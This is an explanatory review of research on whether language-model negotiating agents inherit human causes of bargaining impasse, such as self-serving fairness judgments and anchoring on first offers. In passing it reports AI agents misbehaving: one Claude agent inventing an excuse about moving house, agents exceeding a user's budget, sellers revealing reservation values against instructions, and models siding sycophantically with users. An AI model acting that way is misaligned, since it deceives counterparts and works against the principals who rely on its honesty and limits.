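# Whether language-model negotiators inherit human causes of bargaining impasse

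## How bargaining fails, and what it would mean for a language model to inherit a cause

A bargaining impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though some deal would have left both sides better off. For example, a plaintiff and a defendant reach an impasse when they go to trial and pay their lawyers more than the sum that separated them. Psychologists and economists partly trace such failures to the way people think. Negotiators hold self-serving ideas of what is fair, fix on the first number they hear, overestimate their chances, distrust whatever the other side proposes, and refuse to put a price on some things.

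Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate too. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people who haggle, take offence and walk out, so they may have picked up the human causes of impasse. Or they may bargain quite differently, and fail or succeed for reasons that no human negotiator shares.

People often fail to reach agreement when they negotiate. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) reports a survey in which respondents said that 29% of their most recent negotiations had ended without agreement. It also cites a count of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended that way. Both figures include negotiations that should have failed because no price would have suited both parties. These are hard to separate from missed deals because nobody observes how much a buyer would have been willing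 to pay. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) inferred limits on these private values from offers made on eBay. For one popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%. At least 46% of the possible deals therefore fell through. For the median product in the sample, the figure was 37%.

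### The arithmetic of a lost deal

In *Language of Bargaining*, Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) paid pairs of people to negotiate a house sale, an exercise from business-school teaching. The asking price was $240,000. The researchers privately told each person what the house was worth to them, $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each should accept given what it gets if talks fail. The bargaining zone is the range of terms that both reservation values allow, which here is $10,000 wide. A sale at $220,000 would be a losing deal for the seller, meaning it would leave the seller worse off than no deal.

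The problem was simple, and pairs earned no bonus unless they agreed, yet some failed to settle. The agreement rate, meaning the share of negotiations that end in a deal, was 97.2% among the 178 pairs who talked and 90.0% among the 230 pairs who could exchange only numbers.

Now suppose that each party misjudges its position in its own favour. The seller overestimates what it should get by an amount e_s, and so holds out for $225,000 + e_s. The buyer underestimates what it should pay by e_b, and stops at $235,000 − e_b. They can agree only if the first figure is no higher than the second, which comes to

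e_s + e_b ≤ $10,000.

The two errors together must fit inside the bargaining zone.

| Seller's error | Buyer's error | Seller holds out for | Buyer stops at | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $225,000 | $235,000 | $10,000 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $228,000 | $232,000 | $4,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $231,000 | $229,000 | none; $2,000 apart |
| $6,000 | $0 | $231,000 | $235,000 | $4,000 |

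If each side errs by $3,000, there is still a $4,000 range of prices that both would accept, and they may never notice that they were wrong. If each errs by $6,000, no price satisfies both, although any price between $225,000 and $235,000 would have left neither of them worse off than walking away. An error of $6,000 is not outlandish, since it is under 3% of the value of the house.

In the last row, only the seller is biased, and a deal is still possible. If the parties split the remaining bargaining range evenly, the house sells for $233,000, which is $3,000 more than the $230,000 two unbiased parties would have reached by splitting evenly. People can gain from a self-serving error as long as it doesn't prevent the sale, which may be one reason they do not unlearn it.

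A given error is more likely to cause an impasse when the bargaining zone is narrow. An experiment with a very wide zone could record almost no impasses even if its negotiators were badly biased. Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that common research exercises have zones of 72% to 100%, compared with roughly 5% in car purchases. The house sale is more realistic, with a zone of about 4% of the asking price.

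Bargainers can also accept deals they should have rejected, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that they bargained well. A seller who underrates its position may accept less than its reservation value, and people sometimes agree to terms worse than their alternatives, which Schweinsberg and colleagues call agreement bias. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that in simulated consumer sales, some language-model buyers exceeded the user's budget, some language-model sellers went below wholesale cost, and other agents got stuck in long loops without agreeing.

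### Motives, limits of thought, and strategy

*Why Negotiations Fail* (Mnookin, 1993) lists four barriers to agreement: strategic behaviour, conflicts of interest between a party and its representative, cognitive errors, and reactive devaluation, which means valuing a proposal less because the opposing side made it. *Relational Barriers* (Bland and Ross, 2008) summarises a later scheme that divides barriers into structural, strategic and psychological ones. Structural barriers, such as poor channels of communication, lie in the setting, so it helps to leave them aside when asking about language models. It also helps to divide the psychological barriers into motives and misjudgements, because the two need not carry over to a model in the same way.

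Some people fail to agree because their motive is to win, to be right, or to punish. Schweinsberg and colleagues review experiments in which negotiators gave up money to punish an angry counterpart. The same researchers also asked people about their latest failed negotiation, and 39% described a failure that one side had wanted, while 17% described one that both had wanted.

A motive can prevent the house sale without any error of judgment. If walking out on a rude buyer is worth $11,000 to the seller, the zone of prices both sides would accept disappears. This is easier to call an impasse when an agent does the bargaining, because the principal, the person or firm the agent represents, loses the sale and gets none of the satisfaction. When the seller bargains in person, one could object that there is no impasse, since the seller got what it wanted.

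Cognitive limits can also affect bargaining without any such wish. A negotiator may anchor on a number, usually the first offer, and shift later judgments and offers towards it. A negotiator may also be poorly calibrated, with more confidence in their judgments than their accuracy justifies.

The remaining cause is strategy under private information. A seller who alone knows its reservation value can gain by pretending that it is higher, at the risk of losing the sale, and economists have proved that this can stop deals between fully rational parties. But in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen estimated that 17% to 24% of pairs in wholesale used-car bargaining failed to trade although a trade would have benefited both, and concluded that private information was not the sole cause.

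The borders between these groups are blurry. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair or likely whatever favours one's own side, looks like both an error of thought and a product of motive. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace it to selective evaluation of information, and people's wishes seem to drive that selection. The groups are still useful because they differ as evidence of inheritance. Strategic failure threatens any negotiator with a secret, so finding it in a language model would tell us little about what the model took from people, whereas finding spite would tell us much more.

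### How a language model comes to negotiate for someone

A language model becomes a negotiator in three steps. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first two. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including books, news articles and forum threads. Doing this well requires some grasp of how people behave as well as grammar. Marks and colleagues gave a pretrained model the beginning of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, while David secretly wants the same job. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some working picture of what a person with divided loyalties does, and continuing a transcript of a soured negotiation would require a similar picture of an insulted seller.

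Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues favour the view that this selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned to imitate, the Assistant, without erasing the others. The Assistant's traits then largely explain how the product behaves. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, describes human-like behaviour as the default outcome of training.

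If that is right, a language model could well inherit human bargaining habits too. But a model that can portray a stubborn seller need not be stubborn when it speaks as the Assistant, just as a novelist can write a miser without being one. Post-training for helpfulness might even make the Assistant give in too easily. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

The last step is the prompt, the text that contains the finished model's instructions for a particular case. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used prompts to set up the same house sale for four small OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Seller prompts stated the asking price and the lowest acceptable price, and required a message, an offer and a yes-or-no signal of agreement at every turn. The models negotiated in self-play, with copies of the same model on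 both sides.

Prompts can also express real people's wishes. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for which Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's interview was turned into instructions for an agent, which then bargained without checking back with the employee. In the run that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

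The snowboards and the money belonged to the employees, so an agent that overpaid lost nothing. It also had no reputation of its own to protect in the office afterwards. One employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, but the agent was still spending her money. Human negotiators' pride and resentment are tied to real stakes. A language model has no stake in the outcome, so it is not obvious what would give it a motive such as the wish to punish.

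Even without such motives, a model could show the same behaviour, because it has learned how people who have them write. One agent in Anthropic's market made up an excuse for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. An agent playing that part could also break off talks over an insult.

### Three claims inside one

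To say that a model inherits a cause of impasse is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

For a language model to inherit a human cause of impasse, it has to show the same behaviour as people. If people playing the seller judge a higher price to be fair than people playing the buyer do, a model given the same facts should also judge a higher price to be fair as the seller than as the buyer.

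An inherited cause also has to come from training and not only from the prompt. Shah and colleagues told one seller agent to "believe it is one of the best properties in the area". If that agent overvalues the house, it is following instructions. The same doubt applies to one of their main findings, that buyer agents fixed on $225,000. The buyer prompts they print name $225,000 as the target price, though these prompts come from variants of the sale with a strong or a weak buyer. If the prompts for the basic sale did too, the fixation may have little to do with what the models learned from people. However, prompts do not determine everything. In Anthropic's market, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on their prices once the analysis controlled for higher asking prices.

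Finally, the behaviour has to make talks fail, not just move the price. For people, at least one bias meets this standard. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 49 pairs of business students negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit after each student had predicted what a judge would award. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. This correlation could have other explanations, but the researchers also asked the students in half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap was smaller in these pairs, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

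In the house sale, by contrast, the language models' median prices were lower than the human price but still within the bargaining zone. When the agents could talk freely, the median was between $225,000 and $228,500 depending on the model, while human pairs settled at $230,000. The difference is real, and at $225,000 the seller gains nothing from the sale.

Self-play may hide a bias of this kind. Self-serving errors widen the gap between human negotiators because each party leans towards its own side. But if two copies of a model both lean towards a low price, the buyer offers too little and the seller asks for too little, so their errors cancel and they agree at once.

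## Self-serving judgments of what is fair

Reasonable people can disagree about what is fair because several rules of fairness may fit the same case. Babcock and colleagues describe a study by Messick and Sentis in which participants judged what a worker deserved for 10 hours of work when another worker had received $25 for 7 hours. Participants in the place of the 10-hour worker answered $35.24 on average, and those in the place of the 7-hour worker answered $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give $35.71 and equal total pay would give $25, so the first group's average was close to equal hourly pay, while the second's was about halfway between the two rules.

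Disagreement about what is fair becomes expensive when both sides have to agree on one figure. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain knowing that failure to settle would start a strike costly to both sides. The strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased in their own favour.

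### The lawsuit experiments

The best-known experiments on this bias use a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has the same pages. Each then writes down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guesses what a judge who read the file awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earns a bonus, so nobody gains by exaggerating it.

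Then they have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both submit an offer, and if the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they still disagree at the end, each side has spent $25,000 on fees and the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

These fees create the bargaining zone. A trial would leave the plaintiff with $30,560 − $25,000 = $5,560 and cost the defendant $55,560, so an immediate settlement anywhere between those figures is better for both. But the participants have to guess the award. Suppose the plaintiff predicts P, the defendant predicts D, and each side would still lose F in fees by fighting to the end. If they care only about money, the plaintiff holds out for P − F and the defendant stops at D + F. They have room for a deal only if

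P − D ≤ 2F.

2F is $50,000 before the first round of offers and falls by $10,000 with each failed round, because settling can't recover money already spent on lawyers. A pair whose predictions are $25,000 apart therefore has room for a deal only in the first three rounds.

Babcock and colleagues report that, across the series of experiments that began in 1993, plaintiffs' predictions of the award averaged almost twice those of defendants, and pairs with larger gaps between their predictions were less likely to settle. In the 1993 experiment, the disputants seemed to care more about a settlement they considered fair than about their expected payoff, which would make some of them refuse offers that they should accept under the formula.

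The gap might be linked to impasse only because stubborn people are also optimistic. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) addressed this by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and written down both judgments. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made.

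Participants who knew their role while reading ended in impasse more often. According to Autor, when participants learned their role no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in the two sides' beliefs, which suggests that the timing worked by changing those beliefs. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

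In the 1997 experiment, participants who listed the weaknesses of their own case were less biased and spent less on legal fees. Without the list, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, and the average pair spent $27,308 on legal fees. With it, the gap was $4,676 and the fees were $13,478. The same researchers had earlier told disputants about the bias, but this changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate, because people expected their opponent to be biased and thought they themselves were immune.

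A weakness of these experiments is that little money was at stake. In the version Autor describes, $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1 to the participants, although the 1997 students bargained for points towards a course grade. The bias seems to exist outside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues cite a field study of pay talks for public school teachers, in which unions and school boards were asked which other districts were a fair comparison. Self-serving answers were associated with impasses. Autor cautions that these answers may have been strategic and that the study was not an experiment.

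### A role may be enough

People show this bias even when they have little or nothing of their own at stake, so a language model may show it too, despite having no damages to collect. In earlier experiments, lawyers and law students made self-serving judgments of fairness on behalf of a client. Stark and Milyavsky built on this work by giving 468 law students the role of counsel for the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case.

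In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, participants acted as defence counsel or prosecutor and then predicted the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured their old side after the role had ended, even when they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. The study attributes this to coherence effects, in which people distort separate pieces of information until they all support the favoured conclusion.

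Spamann (2024) therefore prefers the name "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" or "motivated reasoning", which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. If the bias remains when people no longer have any reason to want the conclusion, wanting it can't be the whole explanation. Real lawyers also predict outcomes that favour their own side, but Spamann notes that the comparison is confounded because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning roles at random.

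A language model could more plausibly inherit self-serving bias if being assigned a role is enough to cause it, because the model would not have to acquire something like a motive, such as greed or pride. The instruction "you represent the plaintiff" might then bias a model as it does a law student.

### Models as judges of their own share

The model studies discussed here use related tasks. None repeats the lawsuit experiment or has agents bargain over a settlement.

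Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest division of a few indivisible items among three people. The prompt stated how much each person valued each item. In some versions the model was an outsider, and in others it was one of the three. The table shows the total value of the items one person received in the model's most frequent division, first when the model was an outsider and then when it took that person's place. Cases A and B differ in how much people valued the items.

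| Model | Case A, second person | Case A, third person | Case B, second person | Case B, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |

A self-serving model would give itself more than it gave the same person as an outsider. That happened clearly in three of the 16 comparisons, and the model took clearly less in four. In the other nine its choice was effectively the same. (The change from 52 to 54 reflects slightly different item values in the two versions.)

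Some of the apparent generosity looks like error. In both of its losses, Claude left unallocated an item worth 20 to itself and no more than 4 to anyone else, which helped nobody. Shuffling the order of the people or the items also changed the most common answer of every model except GPT-4o, so a shift of this size between roles may have little to do with the model's stake in the result.

The models also had no human bias to copy here, since people in the questionnaire study that supplied the cases divided the items in much the same way whether or not they were one of the recipients. This is probably because the prompt states every value exactly, which leaves much less to interpret than the 27 pages of conflicting testimony in the accident file. A model could therefore divide the items impartially and still interpret the testimony in favor of its own side.

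In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions that 150 people had answered, always in the first person. Four pirates share ten items, and the model is told which items it gets and what each item is worth to it. In one example, it receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together, out of a treasure it values at $236, and is asked whether that is acceptable. The share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. It may still not be envy-free, a stricter standard under which nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

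Most models found far fewer shares acceptable than people did. When participants could see everyone's bundle, people accepted 86% of the shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 19% and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 14%, but DeepSeek-70B, a smaller reasoning model, accepted 73%. Most models were also more likely than people to rate a share as fair when it was envy-free.

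The models also traded differently from people. Han and colleagues let them swap bundles with another pirate whose valuations they could see. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, compared with under 50% for people. Most models never chose a swap that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, while many people sometimes did.

A high standard is self-serving only if the judge lowers it for others. Han and colleagues asked each model about its own share but never about the same share going to someone else. A model that finds $73 too little for itself might find it too little for anybody. The written reasoning they examined, from three models, suggests that the question's wording strongly affected how the models judged. When these models saw only their own bundle and were asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether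 it came to a quarter of the total. When they had to decide about a swap, they mostly considered their own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free.

Strict standards can also prevent deals, as Han and colleagues warn, though this depends on what the parties are dividing. If two agents split a sum of money, a proportional share and an envy-free share are both one half, so two strict agents can agree at once. With indivisible items, there may be no division that meets the standard, and an agent that insists on one will reject terms its principal would have accepted. In the lawsuit, neither standard gives a figure, because the fair amount depends on who caused the accident.

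### Credit, blame and advocacy

Self-serving bias also affects how people explain results they share with someone else. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, using a game where two players look for food near a predator. Richer spots are more dangerous. Each player picks a spot, and the pair goes to the midpoint. Each player then divides the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, between the two of them.

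The 764 human players took more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B did the same, but the difference was less than half as large, at 0.031. Unlike the division studies, this experiment found a consistent self-serving bias.

This bias is harder to connect with impasse. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing where to go also showed less of the bias. This connection was weaker in the agents, and it disappeared after Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about its share of the blame thus revealed little about its willingness to compromise. The game also could not end in impasse, because the midpoint rule produced a joint decision whatever the players chose. All the agents ran on one model, with prompts that made some bolder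 than others.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a party's lawyer, or with no assigned role. Other models then checked which facts from each decision the summaries included. Summaries written in the role of a lawyer tended to leave out more facts than neutral ones.

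It is less clear whether the models left out inconvenient facts. Summaries written for the defence included facts favourable to it at a rate 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, depending on which model did the checking. But summaries with no assigned role leaned towards the defence even more, by 4.7 or 4.8 points. The difference between measurement methods was often larger than the effect itself. However, three annotators with Swiss legal training who read a small sample judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries.

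However, these prompts called for partisanship. They instructed the lawyers to summarise the arguments that supported their client and to rebut likely counterarguments, while instructing the judge to be impartial. A lawyer who writes a one-sided brief may still privately advise the client to settle. In the lawsuit experiments, people on opposite sides gave different answers even when they had a reason to be accurate, which is more damaging. Cho and colleagues never asked the models for a private estimate.

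### Whose interest the bias serves

A negotiating agent could favor at least two interests: its own, as the holder of a role, and that of the person it works for. In the pirate game these are the same. In a real negotiation, a model that overrates its principal's case might be showing loyalty or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Either way, its assessment would be bad advice to a principal deciding whether to settle.

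Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models favour the user in 60 disputes between neighbours, roommates, colleagues and relatives. In each prompt, they gave the model both parties' full accounts and asked which side it would take. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side". A model that judged on the merits would favour the same account whichever party was the user.

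Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, favoured the user on average. Christian and Mazor measured the log-odds that each model would side with a given party, and compared them when that party was the user and when it was the opponent. The average difference was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Even the smaller difference is slightly more than the change in log-odds from a 1% to a 99% chance. Qwen2.5-7B favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

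Instructions did not fix the models' bias toward the user. Telling them to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know, left Qwen almost as biased as before and only partly reduced GPT-4.1's bias. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and sided against the user on average. The human disputants who learned about their bias did not become less biased either, although they didn't overcorrect.

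Hiding which party was the user worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model and renamed the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", so the copy couldn't favour the user. They then showed the copy's verdict to the model that knew who the user was. That model usually adopted the verdict, and its bias toward the user shrank considerably.

Some bias remained because the models were more likely to accept the blind verdict when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly partial, since they had already seen the unbiased answer. The models also rarely consulted a blind copy unprompted in these disputes, and often gave it too little information when they did.

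The 1995 lawsuit experiment used a human version of the same remedy by having some people judge the file before they learned which side they would take. People couldn't forget their role once they learned it, but a model's developer can always start a new copy that has never seen the role.

An agent's bias towards its principal reduces the chance of a deal as much as a bias towards itself, because either one widens the gap between what the two sides consider fair. This is also true when a model negotiates with a copy of itself, since the two copies represent different principals and their errors add up instead of cancelling.

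Christian and Mazor cite evidence that sycophancy results from training models on users' preferences during post-training. If so, an agent could behave like a biased litigant without having learned the behaviour from litigants. Pretraining on human text might also contribute, and the experiments on disputes can't separate the two causes.

### How to run the lawsuit with models

None of these studies gives models the lawsuit itself, so the most informative next experiment would be a close copy of the human one. Two agents would read the same file, predict the award, name a fair settlement and then negotiate while legal fees rose. The experimenters would tell half the pairs which side each agent was on before they read the file, and tell the other half just before the talks, after each agent had committed to both figures.

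Most language models process text from beginning to end, so how they interpret a sentence can depend on what came before it but not on what comes after. A role given before the file can therefore affect how the model interprets all the testimony, while a role given after the file but before the prediction can affect only how the model uses what it has already read. Adding this intermediate condition would help to show where a bias enters, which the experiments with people could not do as cleanly.

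Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- The file should be new. The original experiment and its $30,560 award appear in published papers, and a model that recognised the case could recall the answer.
- The prompt should ask for an accurate private prediction and must not tell the agent to believe in its case. Otherwise the experiment would measure obedience, as the Swiss summaries may have done.
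- Some agents should play the party, others should represent it, and others should advise a user who is the party. A bias that appeared only with a user present would point to sycophancy.
- The legal fees should vary, because low fees narrow the bargaining zone and give a small bias a better chance of showing up in the agreement rate.

If models share the human bias, plaintiffs' agents should predict higher awards than defendants' agents when they know their side from the start, and the gap should shrink when they learn it late. Pairs that know their sides from the start should also reach impasse more often. A gap in predictions without extra impasses would mean that the agents had the bias but were flexible enough to settle anyway, as a model trained to be agreeable might be. If predictions matched and talks still failed, self-serving forecasts could not be the cause.

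## Anchoring on opening offers

Anchoring should bring negotiators closer together, whereas self-serving bias pushes them apart. Suppose a buyer would have considered $228,000 a reasonable price for a house but, after hearing the seller ask for $240,000, considers $234,000 reasonable. The buyer will probably pay more, but the two sides are also closer to a deal.

First offers affect the prices people negotiate. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, did better, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. Psychologists have two main explanations. A negotiator may start from the first offer and adjust away from it, but stop at the first figure that seems plausible. Or a high price may bring to mind whatever would justify it, such as a house's oak floors and large garden,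 which makes a high counteroffer seem right.

But *Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended recipients and led them to walk away. If the recipient stayed in the talks, an extreme offer could still pull the price in its maker's favour.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the agreed price. Ambitious first offers also led to fewer deals, with an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, though this estimate comes from only 13 of the 374 effects in the analysis. Negotiation researchers have often left impasses out of their results.

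The same researchers then asked 1,052 people to play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers but also made buyers expect the talks to fail, and anger best explained this pessimism.

Opening offers seem to affect the price and the risk of impasse for different reasons. They pull the price toward them because of how people judge numbers, while people walk out largely because of anger. A language model could learn the first effect from human text without the second, in which case it would make worse deals but not fail to reach a deal more often.

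### Telling the seller to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had language models haggle in self-play over 161 items from a collection of online bargaining dialogues. Each agent had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to "offer a higher price than your target price at the initial stage". In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

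The table converts their results into a position between the two targets. At 0% the buyer pays its own target price, and at 100% it pays the seller's.

| Model | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Buyer warned as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Opening high got the seller a higher price with every model, and warning the buyer removed only part of the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the seller's instructions. However, a seller told to open high may also bargain harder afterwards, so the opening offer may not explain the whole effect.

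After each negotiation, the agents completed a satisfaction survey designed for people. Buyers running on GPT-4o and Llama 3 reported slightly more satisfaction when the seller had opened high, even though they paid more. For example, a GPT-4o seller with a target price of $2,550 for an apartment opened at that price and settled at $2,150. When told to open high, it asked for $2,750 and settled at $2,450, and the buyer rated the process and the relationship higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that such buyers counted the seller's concession as a success.

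People tend to react the other way. In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues combined, recipients of ambitious offers felt worse about the negotiation. The model's survey answers show little sign of the resentment that makes people walk out, though they may be unrelated to how it bargains. The opening offer in the apartment example was also mild, at 8% above the seller's target, whereas the plant seller's highest opening was 44% above the most the buyer could pay.

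Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They measured how much the buyer lost to a high opening offer, as a fraction of the gap between its target price and a notional limit on what it should pay. QwQ lost 0.26, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. With a warning, QwQ lost nothing and Qwen2.5 lost 0.20. OpenAI's o1 was no better than GPT-4o without a warning (0.40 against 0.38) but clearly better with one (0.20 against 0.32).

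Reasoning therefore seems to help, at least when the buyer knows what to look for. But these models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.2, in 720 negotiations over supply contracts. The agents agreed sooner with more effort, but the division of the profit did not change significantly. This comparison did not vary the opening offer, so it is only indirect evidence about anchoring.

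Takenami and colleagues gave each agent a random profile on five standard personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. None of the traits correlated with how much a buyer lost to a high opening offer.

### What a correlation with the first price can hide

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in newer models. They ran 100 self-play games with each of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's valuation a random number between 60 and 80. The researchers placed the opening and final prices on a scale from the seller's cost (0) to the buyer's valuation (1). The correlation between the two prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

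Part of this correlation may come from the scale itself. If every seller opened at 60 and every pair settled at 50, the opening couldn't explain any differences in outcome, because it never varies. Yet with a valuation of 80, raising the cost from 20 to 40 would lower the rescaled opening from 0.67 to 0.50 and the rescaled final price from 0.50 to 0.25, because both depend on the same cost.

Sellers tended to open at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever their cost. Ríos and colleagues call this pattern semantic anchoring and interpret it as a pull towards familiar numbers. If they are right, a seller can be anchored without an offer from an opponent.

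Every buyer valued the item at 60 or more, so an opening offer of 50 was also profitable for all of them and could hardly have led to an impasse. A preference for round numbers could prevent a deal if the bargaining zone ran from 51 to 54 and the agents considered only multiples of five, but Ríos and colleagues observed this preference only in opening offers.

### How people and models concede

How far an opening offer pulls the price also depends on the reply. Shah and colleagues compared the way offers changed over time in the house sale, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suits both sides. They fitted this curve to each negotiator's offers:

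y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer and x is the turn. The curve is S-shaped, with little movement at first, then a burst of concessions, then little movement again. The number d is the middle of the curve, b is half the total distance the offers travel, a sets how sudden the burst is, and c sets when it comes.

Shah and colleagues call d the anchor. They describe it both as the opening offer and as the point around which the offers move, and the formula fits the second description better. When the negotiators could talk freely, the median d was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, both close to the middle of the bargaining zone. For buyers run by any of the four models, it was $225,000, the seller's reservation value. For model sellers, it was between $226,500 and $228,000.

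People also ended up near the middle. Heddaya and colleagues, who collected the human data, found a mean price of $229,800 both when pairs could talk and when they could exchange only numbers.

Human and model buyers also differed in the timing of their concessions. Human buyers made their rapid concessions in about 36% of the negotiation and otherwise changed their offers little. For model buyers, the figure ranged from 61% to 99%, so they conceded more or less continuously. Model sellers were much closer to human sellers in their timing.

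Sellers running on three of the four models often revealed their reservation value early, although their instructions forbade it. This makes it harder to claim that the buyers were anchored, because a buyer that knows the seller will take $225,000 has a good reason to keep offering it. Some versions of the buyer's prompt also named $225,000 as the target.

The final prices barely depended on bargaining power. Shah and colleagues wrote some versions of the sale in which the seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, and others in which the seller needed to sell fast. When the prompt included details of the house and recent local sales, the median price was $235,000 in both cases between copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and $225,000 in both between copies of GPT-4o-mini. At each of these prices, one side gets the whole gain from the sale.

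*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for a camera, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally returned to $480, which the seller accepted. People rarely retreat from their own offers like this. Oh and colleagues suspect that such moves would stall talks with a human, but here the other model kept negotiating.

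### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator can resist an anchor by thinking about facts that count against it. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, the advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the other side did this. An agent that understood its opponent should therefore be harder to anchor.

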